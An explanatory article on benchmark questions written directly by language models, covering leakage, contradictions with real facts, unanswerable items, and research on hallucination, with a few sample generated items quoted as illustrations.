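# Benchmark questions written directly by language models: invented facts, context-free answers and unanswerable items

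## What a test question needs, and how a model writes one

A benchmark is a set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare language models. People wrote or compiled most of the early ones. Since about 2022, researchers have also had language models write the questions, often along with the answer and the passage that contains it. This is quick and cheap, and it produces questions that are not yet in any model's training data. But many of the resulting questions can be answered without the passage because they rest on familiar facts, others rest on invented facts that conflict with real ones, and some have no answer.

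Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StressEval*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write questions such as this one (with the context very slightly reworded):

- Context: Kel Varrin founded the Starwake Exchange, a platform where independent captains could share hazard reports to improve corridor safety. Varrin, a retired Skyfold Chancellor, stepped down after the Ninth Drift Accord.
- Question: What kind of platform did the retired Skyfold Chancellor initiate?
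- Reference answer: a platform where independent captains could share hazard reports to improve corridor safety.

An item consists of a question, a context and a reference answer. The context is the passage where the model under test should find the answer, and the reference answer, or answer key, is the response that counts as correct. The model that writes the item is the generator, and the model under test is the answering model. The same model may be used for both.

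Nothing in the Starwake passage exists, so an answering model has to use the context. It also has to combine two facts from it: that Varrin is the retired chancellor, and that Varrin founded the Exchange. Researchers call a question of this sort multi-hop. A careless reader will give the name of the platform instead of its kind, and Chen and colleagues planted that trap on purpose. Their starting point was a question in HotpotQA, an older multi-hop benchmark built on Wikipedia, about the type of forum that a former Soviet statesman initiated. Anyone who remembers Mikhail Gorbachev's World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates can answer that without reading anything. (HotpotQA's key for it is a garbled fragment, "Organizations could come together to address global issues", so older tests have their defects too.)

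Multi-hop questions are the usual test for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. A RAG developer wants to know whether the search found the right passages. The score helps show this only if the model needed those passages to answer.

### Answers from memory and answers from a passage

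A closed-book test supplies no context, so a model has to answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights alone. An item in such a test is valid if the question has one correct answer, the key records it, and it is true in the world. An invented fact makes the item invalid. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) deliberately collected thousands of such invalid items to study how models respond to fiction. One of them, written by GPT-4o, offers four celestial events that might herald the return of a sage in the scriptures of the "Zorban faith". No such faith exists, so the key is false whichever event it names, and a model that picks that event has shown no knowledge. Invented subjects belong in a closed-book test only where the right response is to decline, as in a *HalluLens* task (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) that asks about things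 that do not exist.

In a context test the answer should come from the passage, and its truth in the world matters much less. The Starwake item is valid although all of it is fiction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, set two conditions for a test of this kind and attach a number to each. They measure a model's accuracy with the context withheld, and again with only the correct supporting documents supplied (the "gold" condition). From these they compute

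$$\text{leakage} = Acc_{\text{no context}}, \qquad \text{answerability gain} = Acc_{\text{gold}} - Acc_{\text{no context}}.$$

Leakage should be low and the gain high. HotpotQA, released in 2018, now has high leakage. On a sample of 74 of its questions, GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 50% with no context and 84% with the right documents, a gain of 34 points.

The gain can never exceed one minus the leakage, so a small gain may mean that the model already knew the answers. It may also mean that the documents were not enough for the model to find them, which is not rare in generated tests. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented events and then questions on each document. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reused the resulting 7,500 questions and discarded 959 of them, about 13%, because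 a strong model given the source document could not produce the reference answer.

Familiar facts spoil a test of whether a model uses its context, much as invented facts spoil a closed-book test. One generated item in Liu and colleagues' paper asks the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, and the answering model replied "Mexican" without a passage to read. Inventing facts does not reliably prevent answers from memory, because an invented name can match a real one. In another item, the generator made up a band called The Echoes with Alex Chen as lead guitarist, but a real band had that name, and without the passage the answering model named Vic Briggs. When the model also has the passage, it has two candidate answers, so a wrong response does not show whether it misread the text or relied on memory. The leakage figure excludes such cases because "Vic Briggs" is marked incorrect.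 Liu and colleagues therefore count them separately as "factual inconsistency", or more plainly, contradiction: a confident answer, given without the context, that differs from the reference answer.

An item's validity therefore depends partly on the answering model. The *Pan's Labyrinth* question would fairly test whether a model uses the context if that model had no training data about cinema.

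### Writing an item from a prompt alone

The film question and the band question both came from direct generation, in which a model writes an item without a source document, database or program to supply the facts. The researcher gives the model an instruction and a sample item, in this case one from an existing benchmark. Liu and colleagues told the model to keep the sample's type of reasoning and difficulty, to use entirely different entities and facts, and to make the context necessary for the answer. The model then wrote a new question, context and reference answer.

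A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Write $I$ for the instruction and $s$ for the sample item. If the model writes the question $q$, the context $c$ and the answer $a$ in that order, the probability of the whole item is

$$P(q, c, a \mid I, s) = P(q \mid I, s)\; P(c \mid q, I, s)\; P(a \mid q, c, I, s).$$

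The generator produces every part of the item from the same weights and never looks anything up. The answer usually agrees with the context because the model conditions on the context when it writes the answer, but nothing comparable makes the context agree with the facts. Nothing ensures that another model will need the context, either. The instruction to make the context necessary is just more text for the generator to condition on, and the generator gets no feedback on whether it followed that instruction. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, at most 11% of the directly generated questions were free of both leakage and contradiction.

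Zhou and colleagues used a simpler prompt with no sample question. They named a topic such as physics, asked for a hard multiple-choice question about a completely made-up concept, and told the model not to hint that the concept was fictional. In a second version, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph about an invented concept, then a question that a reader could answer from the paragraph.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues split the task into more steps. GPT-4o first wrote 100 short premises, each prompted by a few random words and a year so that the events would differ. It expanded each premise into a list of people, places and other details, turned the list into documents in five styles, including news reports, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and wrote questions on each document. The same model then tried to answer every question twice, once without the document and once with it. All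 the facts still come from the model's weights, but they are fixed before it writes the questions, so a researcher can check each question against them.

In grounded generation, the facts come from a document $d$ that the researcher supplies, and the model samples only the question and the answer, $P(q, a \mid d, I)$. In a typical example, *S³-R1* (2026) prompts the model to write a question that a reader can answer only from the supplied documents, using all of them. A second prompt then checks whether the documents yield an answer. *LakeQuest* (2026) gives the model documentation pages for published models and datasets, and instructs it to write the question as though it could not see those pages, which keeps the wording close to what a real user might type.

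An outside source makes it possible to check the answer key, but the fact may still be familiar to the answering model. All of HotpotQA's questions are based on Wikipedia articles, and half of the sampled questions leaked.

### Two senses of hallucination

Made-up text in a model's output is usually called hallucination, and Bang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the model's input or is not supported by it. In their example, a model is supposed to answer from a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town, but it answers Paris. That answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it conflicts with the document. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and can be neither supported nor refuted by the input, such as generated praise for the collection of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed.

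Bang and colleagues distinguish both senses of hallucination from factuality, which is correctness against some outside authority. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. This distinction is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a substitute. For generated test items, the workable version of the second sense is text without support in the training data or in the world.

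Direct generation makes extrinsic hallucination likely, since there is no source document to conflict with. The invented passage then becomes another model's input. If that model reads about Alex Chen and answers "Vic Briggs", it commits an intrinsic hallucination as a result of the generator's extrinsic one.

However, invention is not always a mistake. The prompts for *NeoQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about generated news events, require every named entity to be fictional and unlike any real entity or known fictional one. The Echoes was a problem because the name was already in use.

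### Why people hand the job to models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write evaluations directly, to test for new kinds of model behaviour. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues credited that work with scale, low cost and easy replication, but thought the results were hard to interpret because the tests lacked structure. They gave the model less freedom by drawing up a template for stories about what a person sees, wants and believes. GPT-4 filled each slot with a single sentence, and the sentences were then joined together. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk; whether Noor sees the swap determines what she believes is in the jug. Two hundred filled templates gave 5,000 items, and human raters preferred a sample of them to crowd-written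 questions. These stories don't depend on facts about the world, so leaked facts and contradictions could do little damage, which makes them easier to write than questions about bands and film directors.

*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) still cites shorter development time as a reason to have models write questions, along with the chance to produce items in fields where experts have written few. Another reason is that contamination makes old benchmarks less reliable. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, defines contamination as the appearance of test material in training, which means a high score can reflect memory rather than skill. It cites GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models, which did much worse on programming problems published after their release or training cutoff.

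*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways benchmark questions get into training data. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. Fine-tuning sets contain practice questions that imitate the benchmark, and some developers include its questions intentionally to climb a leaderboard. Filters that look for matching strings miss paraphrases. By 2025, Bang and colleagues judged that TruthfulQA, a well-known test of common misconceptions, was saturated because it was in training data. They also found incorrect answers in its key.

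For context tests, Liu and colleagues call the process benchmark aging. Besides HotpotQA, they tested GPT-5 without any context on two more benchmarks, and it scored 63% on WikiHop and 75% on QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These scores establish leakage but are weaker evidence of aging, because a single measurement can't show a trend and a model can learn a singer's nationality from Wikipedia without any exposure to the benchmark. Some leakage existed early on. *Large Language Models* notes that the retrieval system of Patrick Lewis and colleagues sometimes answered correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer.

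A generator can replace questions that are no longer useful on demand, and most of the systems from 2025 and 2026 use this ability in some way. HalluLens produces new questions at every evaluation instead of keeping a fixed set. Chen and colleagues give the generator the questions that a strong model has just got wrong. In *Autodata* (2026), a system for making synthetic data, several agents draft candidate questions in parallel and a script tries them on other models. The system's rules exclude answers that are bare integers because they are too easy to guess. The practice is now established enough that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate course textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, has a section on generating evaluation data.

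Methods for checking generated data have developed more slowly. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies judge generated data by its effect on a later task, typically whether a model improves after training on it, and seldom inspect the data directly. That is tolerable for training data, but a test has no later task to judge it by, so someone has to examine the items directly.

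## Why a model invents facts that conflict with what models know

Liu and colleagues suggest that contradictions arise because a generator with no source writes about entities that other models already know, and the answering model's parametric knowledge then overrides the generated passage. They did not test this, and their own results fit the second part poorly. They count contradictions with the passage withheld, when there is nothing to override. When GPT-5 had the passage, its accuracy on directly generated questions in the style of HotpotQA rose from 19% to 69%, so it usually followed the text. The first part, that generators stay close to known entities, is more plausible. Several studies bear on it, although most had other purposes and their link to benchmark writing is an inference.

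### What the instruction leaves open

Liu and colleagues asked for different entities and facts, which is a weaker requirement than fictional ones. The *Pan's Labyrinth* question, generated from their sample about a reggae singer's nationality, fully meets that requirement. It fails only the further requirement that a reader should need the context to answer it.

A generator can meet the further requirement with real facts too obscure for other models or with made-up facts, which are easier to write. But it also has to keep the sample's type of question, so it makes up a familiar kind of fact, such as who a band's lead guitarist is or who directed a film. If the band's name already belongs to a real band, the question already has a true answer, and the invented one conflicts with it.

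This explanation is an inference from the prompt and from how sampling works. Liu and colleagues compared direct generation with other ways of obtaining questions, but they did not vary the requirements one at a time. Running the same generator with each requirement removed in turn would show which ones lead the model to invent conflicting facts.

### Well-known topics and names already in use

There is a little direct evidence that generators prefer familiar subjects. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 propose topics for test questions and then write the questions. In preliminary runs, GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics, which made the questions too easy. The paper gives no figures for this.

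They reported that ChatGPT scored above 97% on LM-Examiner, an earlier benchmark whose questions a model had written from memory, but only about 60% on their own questions, which GPT-4 wrote with the help of Wikipedia articles and other outside material. The comparison is suggestive, but writing from memory can't account for the whole gap, because their system also searches for topics that models get wrong. In addition, neither benchmark is a context test.

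When the researcher does not name a topic, a model is likely to write about a much-discussed one, because such topics carry more weight in the distribution it learned from text. If it reproduces the facts correctly, other models may be able to answer the question without reading the context. If it changes the facts to make the question new, the question contradicts what other models learned in training.

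Invented names probably show the same tendency, though this too is an inference. A model naming a fictional band will favour names that look like band names, and many of those already belong to real bands. The risk of a match grows with the number of names. If each name had a one-in-ten chance of matching something real, and the matches were independent, an item with five names would have a 41% chance of containing at least one match ($1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$). The one-in-ten figure is only illustrative, and a match does harm only if the answering model knows the namesake and the question depends on it.

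One result supports the inference. Liu and colleagues asked the same generator, GPT-4o-mini, only for replacement names that models were unlikely to know. It supplied names such as "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the researchers found no contradictions in the resulting items. However, those items also kept the structure of existing questions, so the names may not fully explain the difference.

### Models that reject their own answers

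Another possibility is that the generator has the correct fact but writes something else. Models sometimes reject their own output. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measures how often a model's answers match its own judgments of them. The model answers a generator query, then judges that answer in response to a validator query. Generator-validator consistency is the percentage of cases in which the two responses agree.

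If the test always asked for correct answers, a model that approved everything would score 100%. In some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore asked at random for a correct or an incorrect answer. The model is consistent on a question if its later verdict matches the type of answer requested. For closed-book trivia, the model instead wrote one correct and one misleading answer to the same question, for example "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name. It then saw both in random order and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 50% on average.

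GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, but its score varied widely between tasks. It scored 52% on a task about conflicting instructions, 62% on an arithmetic puzzle and 95.3% on trivia questions, the task most like writing factual items. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a generator would reject its own factual items. On trivia, GPT-3.5 scored 89.6% and Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, scored 79.9%. Disagreement of 5% to 20% is too small to explain why Liu and colleagues found contradictions in more than half of their directly generated questions. However, these models date from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini was not among them. High consistency also would not make the items true, since a model can consistently approve its own mistakes.

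The 2023 test examines only the answers that a model actually gives. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared scores for a whole range of candidate answers, including unlikely ones. For a candidate $a$, they computed the log-odds that the model produces it and the log-odds that the model approves it:

$$\ell_G = \log\frac{p(a)}{1-p(a)}, \qquad \ell_V = \log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}.$$

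$p(a)$ was calculated from the first token of the answer. In a consistent model, the two scores rise and fall together. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, their correlation was 0.76 for questions about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, and 0.58 for synonyms. Among correct answers only, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33. The model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

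This version may be more relevant to item writing, because a generator that must avoid familiar facts has to choose less likely words, and a single top answer gives little information about those. However, the models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested had only two or three billion parameters, and training can narrow the gap. Their method raised the correlation for categories to 0.94.

### Ignorance, and error despite knowledge

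A model can answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact or despite having it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They first put each question to a model six times in a plain format, once taking the most likely answer and five times sampling with some randomness. They counted a question as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if all six were wrong, and set aside the few in between. Then they asked the known questions again under altered prompts. The mildest told the model to be factual and precise. Another described a weak student named Bob taking a hard test, and contained typos. The harshest placed three wrong question-and-answer pairs before the real question.

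The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after being instructed to be truthful and accurate. The prompt with wrong examples caused the most errors. A generator works under somewhat similar conditions, since each detail it invents becomes part of the text it continues, but the models in this experiment were not writing test items.

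In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) left out the wrong examples and added prompts modelled on ordinary requests. Error rates on known questions still ranged from about 4% to 14%. To check whether they had correctly separated errors made despite knowledge from those made from ignorance, they computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on correct and incorrect answers, then added it to the activations as the model answered. This "steering" supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right one. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, against 5% to 7% of those made from ignorance. The gap supports the distinction, although steering should have corrected almost none of the errors made from ignorance if the sorting were perfect.

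In the 2024 experiment, adding an instruction to be factual regardless of problems in the text fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but never more than about 3% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. Telling a generator to avoid real names should therefore help only with the names it knows.

The same distinction leaves three explanations for Alex Chen, the invented guitarist of the Echoes. GPT-4o-mini may never have learned about the real band. It may have learned about the band but failed to produce the guitarist's name. Or it may have followed the instruction to write new facts and chosen a band name already in use, which would not be a recall error. Asking GPT-4o-mini six times, with no passage, who played lead guitar in the Echoes would show whether it had learned the fact, but not why it wrote something else.

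### Why facts missing from training lead to errors

Mathematics partly explains errors from ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model's rate of false statements is tied to how badly it would do at telling valid statements from false ones. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The proof concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and assumes that the corpus contains no errors.

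Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and an error set $\mathcal{E}$. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a statement from $\mathcal{E}$. Now use the model as a judge. Half the statements put to it come from the same source as the training text and are valid; the other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. The model accepts a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of statements it misjudges. Kalai and colleagues showed that

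$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

If the judge accepts some false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it must produce false statements at least as often as the judge accepts a random false one. If the judge rejects some true statements, a calibrated model gives everything the judge rejects about the same total probability as those true statements have in the training distribution. Very little of that probability can go to true statements, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them with at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ each, so the rest goes to false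 ones. Each type of misjudgement affects only half of the test, which gives the factor of two.

Take a thousand people and ignore leap years. There are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones. Suppose the source of the training text mentions everyone equally often, but the model has seen only 800 of the birthdays. It gives each of those a probability of 1/1,000, and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of these guesses then has a probability just below the threshold of 1/364,000. As a judge, the model accepts the 800 birthdays that it has seen and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 200 unseen true birthdays, a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.1$. With $\delta = 0$, the inequality gives

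$$\text{err} \ge 0.2 - \frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000} \approx 0.197.$$

The actual rate is $0.2 \times 364/365$, or about 0.199, so nearly one in five of the model's statements is false, even though its training data contains no false statements.

Kalai and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error rate for facts without a pattern, using only the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on facts that appear many times, such as national capitals. A generator writing about minor bands from memory has the same problem as a model recalling rarely mentioned birthdays.

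The argument does not extend to a request for fiction. Every term in the inequality depends on which statements count as errors, and an invented person in an invented story is not an error. Kalai and colleagues exempt fiction when they discuss what later training should prevent. Redefining an error as an invented passage whose names already belong to something real would conflict with the proof's assumption that the training text contains no errors, because published fiction is full of real names. The proof also does not cover mistakes that nobody can identify from the prompt and response alone, such as a conflict with another model's knowledge.

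The inequality holds for any model, but training after pretraining, which all commercial generators have had, can worsen calibration and make $\delta$ large. The guaranteed minimum may then be zero. The theorem explains why a model that tries to state a rare fact in a directly generated item will often get it wrong, but it does not give a rate of contradictions.

Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, on a trade-off between accuracy and variety. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. This is only an analogy for direct generation, but a close one. A generator that stays with famous subjects writes items that leak, but it makes things up when it moves to less famous ones.

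### Whose knowledge an item contradicts

Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the generator contradicts its own knowledge, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the items and stronger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered them. If GPT-4o-mini never learned who played guitar in the Echoes, the name Alex Chen conflicts only with what the answering model knows.

Even models of similar size know different things. In the 2025 follow-up, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of their three models, dividing the number of questions both could answer by the number at least one could answer. The result was about 0.82 for TriviaQA and 0.64 for Natural Questions. If two models know equally many answers, each therefore lacks about a tenth of what the other knows on TriviaQA and about a fifth on Natural Questions. The errors that models made despite knowing the answer overlapped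 far less, with scores of 0.09 to 0.16. An item can therefore conflict with what one answering model knows but not with what another knows, whichever model wrote it.

A model that confidently contradicts an invented fact may also be guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, just like a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong expansions. If a generator had used those letters for an invented organisation, all three replies would have counted as contradictions even though none was based on knowledge.

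Guessing probably isn't the main source of the contradictions Liu and colleagues found. A model that habitually guessed should also have produced many contradictions on the items with replaced names, but they found none there. In their printed examples, the answering model responds to the replaced names with "Unknown" or "Unclear". It seems to have answered confidently mainly when a name was familiar.

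Researchers could settle individual cases by applying the six-sample test to both models. If the generator names the real guitarist all six times, the item contradicts a fact the generator had learned. If the generator never names him and the answering model always does, the generator hadn't learned the fact. If the answering model gives a different name each time, the contradiction comes from that model's guess.

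### How an invented fact can become knowledge

A model's knowledge can include facts it invented earlier. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) followed six open models through reinforcement learning, a training stage that has a model write several responses to a question and then makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so if a model's reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona but its final answer is correct, training reinforces the whole response, including the false location.

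Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from rewarded responses, turned each into a multiple-choice question with three other plausible options, and tested the model on it at several points in training. Their memorisation score is the average rate of choosing the false statement after the model was rewarded for it, minus the rate just before. The score averaged 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. Models memorised statements they had gone on to retract about as strongly as those they had not retracted. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

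The effect is modest, and picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. But they found that the probability of generating the rewarded statements also rose sharply. So a model asked a question without any context could in principle answer confidently with something it had originally invented. If that answer differed from the key, the mismatch would look like a conflict between a generated item and real knowledge.

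This route requires a change to the model's weights, and writing a benchmark item does not change them, so GPT-4o-mini did not learn about Alex Chen by inventing him. A model could learn about an invented guitarist only if developers later trained it on the item or on other text that repeats the invention.

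## Sorting generated questions by withholding the context

Asking a model a question without the context is the simplest way to find out what it already knows. Liu and colleagues did this with directly generated items and sorted them by the answers. Their study is the most direct measurement so far of how often direct generation produces flawed items.

### The experiment

The sample questions came from three older benchmarks: HotpotQA, WikiHop and QASC. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote new questions in the style of each. Three stronger models from 2025 then answered the new questions, once with no context and once with only the correct passages. The table gives the percentage each model got right, next to its results on the original questions.

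| Style | Answering model | Generated, no context | Generated, with context | Original, no context | Original, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 19 | 69 | 50 | 84 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 78 | 46 | 93 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 64 | 31 | 81 |
| WikiHop | GPT-5 | 39 | 72 | 63 | 83 |
| WikiHop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 88 | 39 | 93 |
| WikiHop | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 73 | 40 | 81 |
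| QASC | GPT-5 | 32 | 73 | 75 | 93 |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 82 | 82 | 99 |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 76 | 77 | 98 |

Direct generation usually reduced leakage. For GPT-5 on QASC, it fell from 75% to 32%. The prompt had asked for questions that need the context, but models still answered at least 18% of them without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of answering from memory was three points higher on the generated WikiHop-style questions than on the originals, a difference well within chance.

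The answerability gain, which is accuracy with the context minus accuracy without it, improved less consistently. In four of the nine comparisons, the gain was lower for the generated questions than for the originals because accuracy fell further with the context than without it.

### Leaking, contradicting or neither

Liu and colleagues sorted the items into three groups based on the answers given without context. An item leaks if the answer is correct. It counts as a contradiction if the answer is confident, wrong and in conflict with the generated passage. The remaining items pass. Across the three sets, 19% to 39% of the items leaked, 53% to 70% were contradictions, and 0% to 11% passed.

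The leakage range matches GPT-5's figures and neither of the other models', so the shares evidently describe GPT-5 alone. The ranges also determine the shares for each set. Of the HotpotQA-style items, 19% leaked, so contradictions and passes make up the other 81%. The highest shares for those two outcomes are 70% and 11%, which add up to exactly 81%, so both must belong to this set. The same reasoning gives 39% leaking, 53% contradicting and 8% passing for WikiHop, and 32%, 68% and 0% for QASC.

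The *Pan's Labyrinth* item shows how a generated question can be answerable without its context. The generator worked from a sample WikiHop question about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band. It kept the two steps, first to a person and then to that person's nationality, but replaced the band with a film so famous that the answering model could give the director's nationality without a passage. The model could also answer the original question without a passage, correctly giving the singer's nationality as Italian-Scottish.

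The Echoes item started from a HotpotQA question about which member of the vocal group Cosmos has the lowest range. The answering model replied "Vic Briggs", which is a contradiction under the rule because it is a definite answer and conflicts with the passage, which names Alex Chen as the guitarist.

### Contradicted but still answerable

A reader who has the passage about Alex Chen can answer the question easily. An item is unanswerable only if the question and the passage together do not determine the reference answer, so a test without the passage cannot detect unanswerable items.

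GPT-5 often answered items correctly from the passage even when they contradicted the answer it gave without the passage. With the context, it answered 69 of every 100 HotpotQA-style items correctly. Even if those included all 19 leaking items and all 11 items that passed the rule, the other 39 must be contradictions. At least 39% of all the items, and more than half of the contradictions, were therefore contradictions that GPT-5 answered correctly with the context. This minimum is a calculation from Liu and colleagues' table, not a figure they report. The corresponding minimum is 25% for WikiHop and 41% for QASC.

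This suggests that the pass rate of 0% to 11% is too harsh a measure of direct generation. If a model would otherwise name Vic Briggs but answers Alex Chen when given the passage, it has almost certainly used the passage. An item that contradicts the model's memory is as good as one about a wholly unfamiliar name for showing that a correct answer came from the context, but it is worse for explaining a wrong answer, which may come from memory. A benchmark meant to measure reading alone should leave such items out, but a developer who wants to know whether a system follows its documents might reasonably keep them.

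### Questions missed with the passage supplied

Even with the correct passages, the three models missed 12% to 36% of the generated items, compared with 1% to 19% of the originals. Some of these misses must come from flawed items. The passage may omit a fact that the question needs, the question may fit two people in the passage, or the answer key may be wrong. Other misses occur because the model failed to combine two facts or answered from memory instead of the passage.

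Comparing readers helps to separate the two. On the WikiHop-style items, GPT-5 missed 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 12%. So in every 100 items, Claude must have correctly answered at least 16 that GPT-5 got wrong, which is more than half of GPT-5's misses, though Claude may have known a few of those answers already. But Claude, the best reader on all three sets, still missed 22% of the HotpotQA-style items and 18% of the QASC-style ones, compared with 7% and 1% of the originals. Those gaps are too large to be chance and suggest that some of the generated items are faulty.

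They do not prove that the items were defective, because the new questions may have been harder. Liu and colleagues drew each question and its context as a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. The graphs of the generated items differed from those of the originals by up to 27% in node count and 38% in edge count, even though the prompt had asked for the same reasoning and difficulty.

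Grading also introduces errors. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested what models know in several languages. In a pilot with 200 facts whose answers were originally in Arabic, the number counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30 once the grader accepted alternative forms of the answers. That case is extreme, but even the finished grader was wrong 5% to 13% of the time, mostly because it rejected correct answers. In a no-context test, such a rejection can turn a leaking item into an apparent contradiction. When the context is supplied, it produces a miss that neither the item nor the reader caused.

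*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes testing each question under four conditions: no evidence, the full context, retrieved passages, and the relevant evidence alone. If a model fails with the full context but succeeds with the relevant evidence alone, it probably had trouble finding the fact. If several strong models fail even with the relevant evidence alone, someone should check the question.

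### Confident answers about things that do not exist

The three-way rule treats a confident wrong answer as a sign that the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge. But models also answer confidently about things nobody can know. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measures how often this happens.

The benchmark uses names made by recombining pieces of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and a common pattern for historical events produced "Battle for Wagner". Any name that occurred even once in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents, was discarded, leaving 78,572. Some of the entities were then dropped to keep a few common patterns from dominating. The final set has 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 entities such as events and creative works.

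Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six on the full set and the rest on smaller subsets. They asked whether the thing exists, what it is, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judged whether each response abstained, counting expressions of doubt and requests for clarification as abstentions. The hallucination rate is the percentage of responses that did not abstain. To check the judge, Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 responses. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

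The table gives the rates for five of the models on a subset of 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Liu and colleagues' three answering models, gave a location for 40% of the invented entities but accepted only 10% of them as real when asked directly. The difference matters for generated benchmarks because their questions nearly always presuppose that the subject exists, as in "Who is the lead guitarist of The Echoes?"

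The models also mistook invented names for real ones somewhat more often when the names were plausible. The correlations were only about 0.2, but a language model that invents a band will tend to choose a plausible name, so generated items may cause this error more often than Jung and Gonen's recombinations, which were sometimes clumsy.

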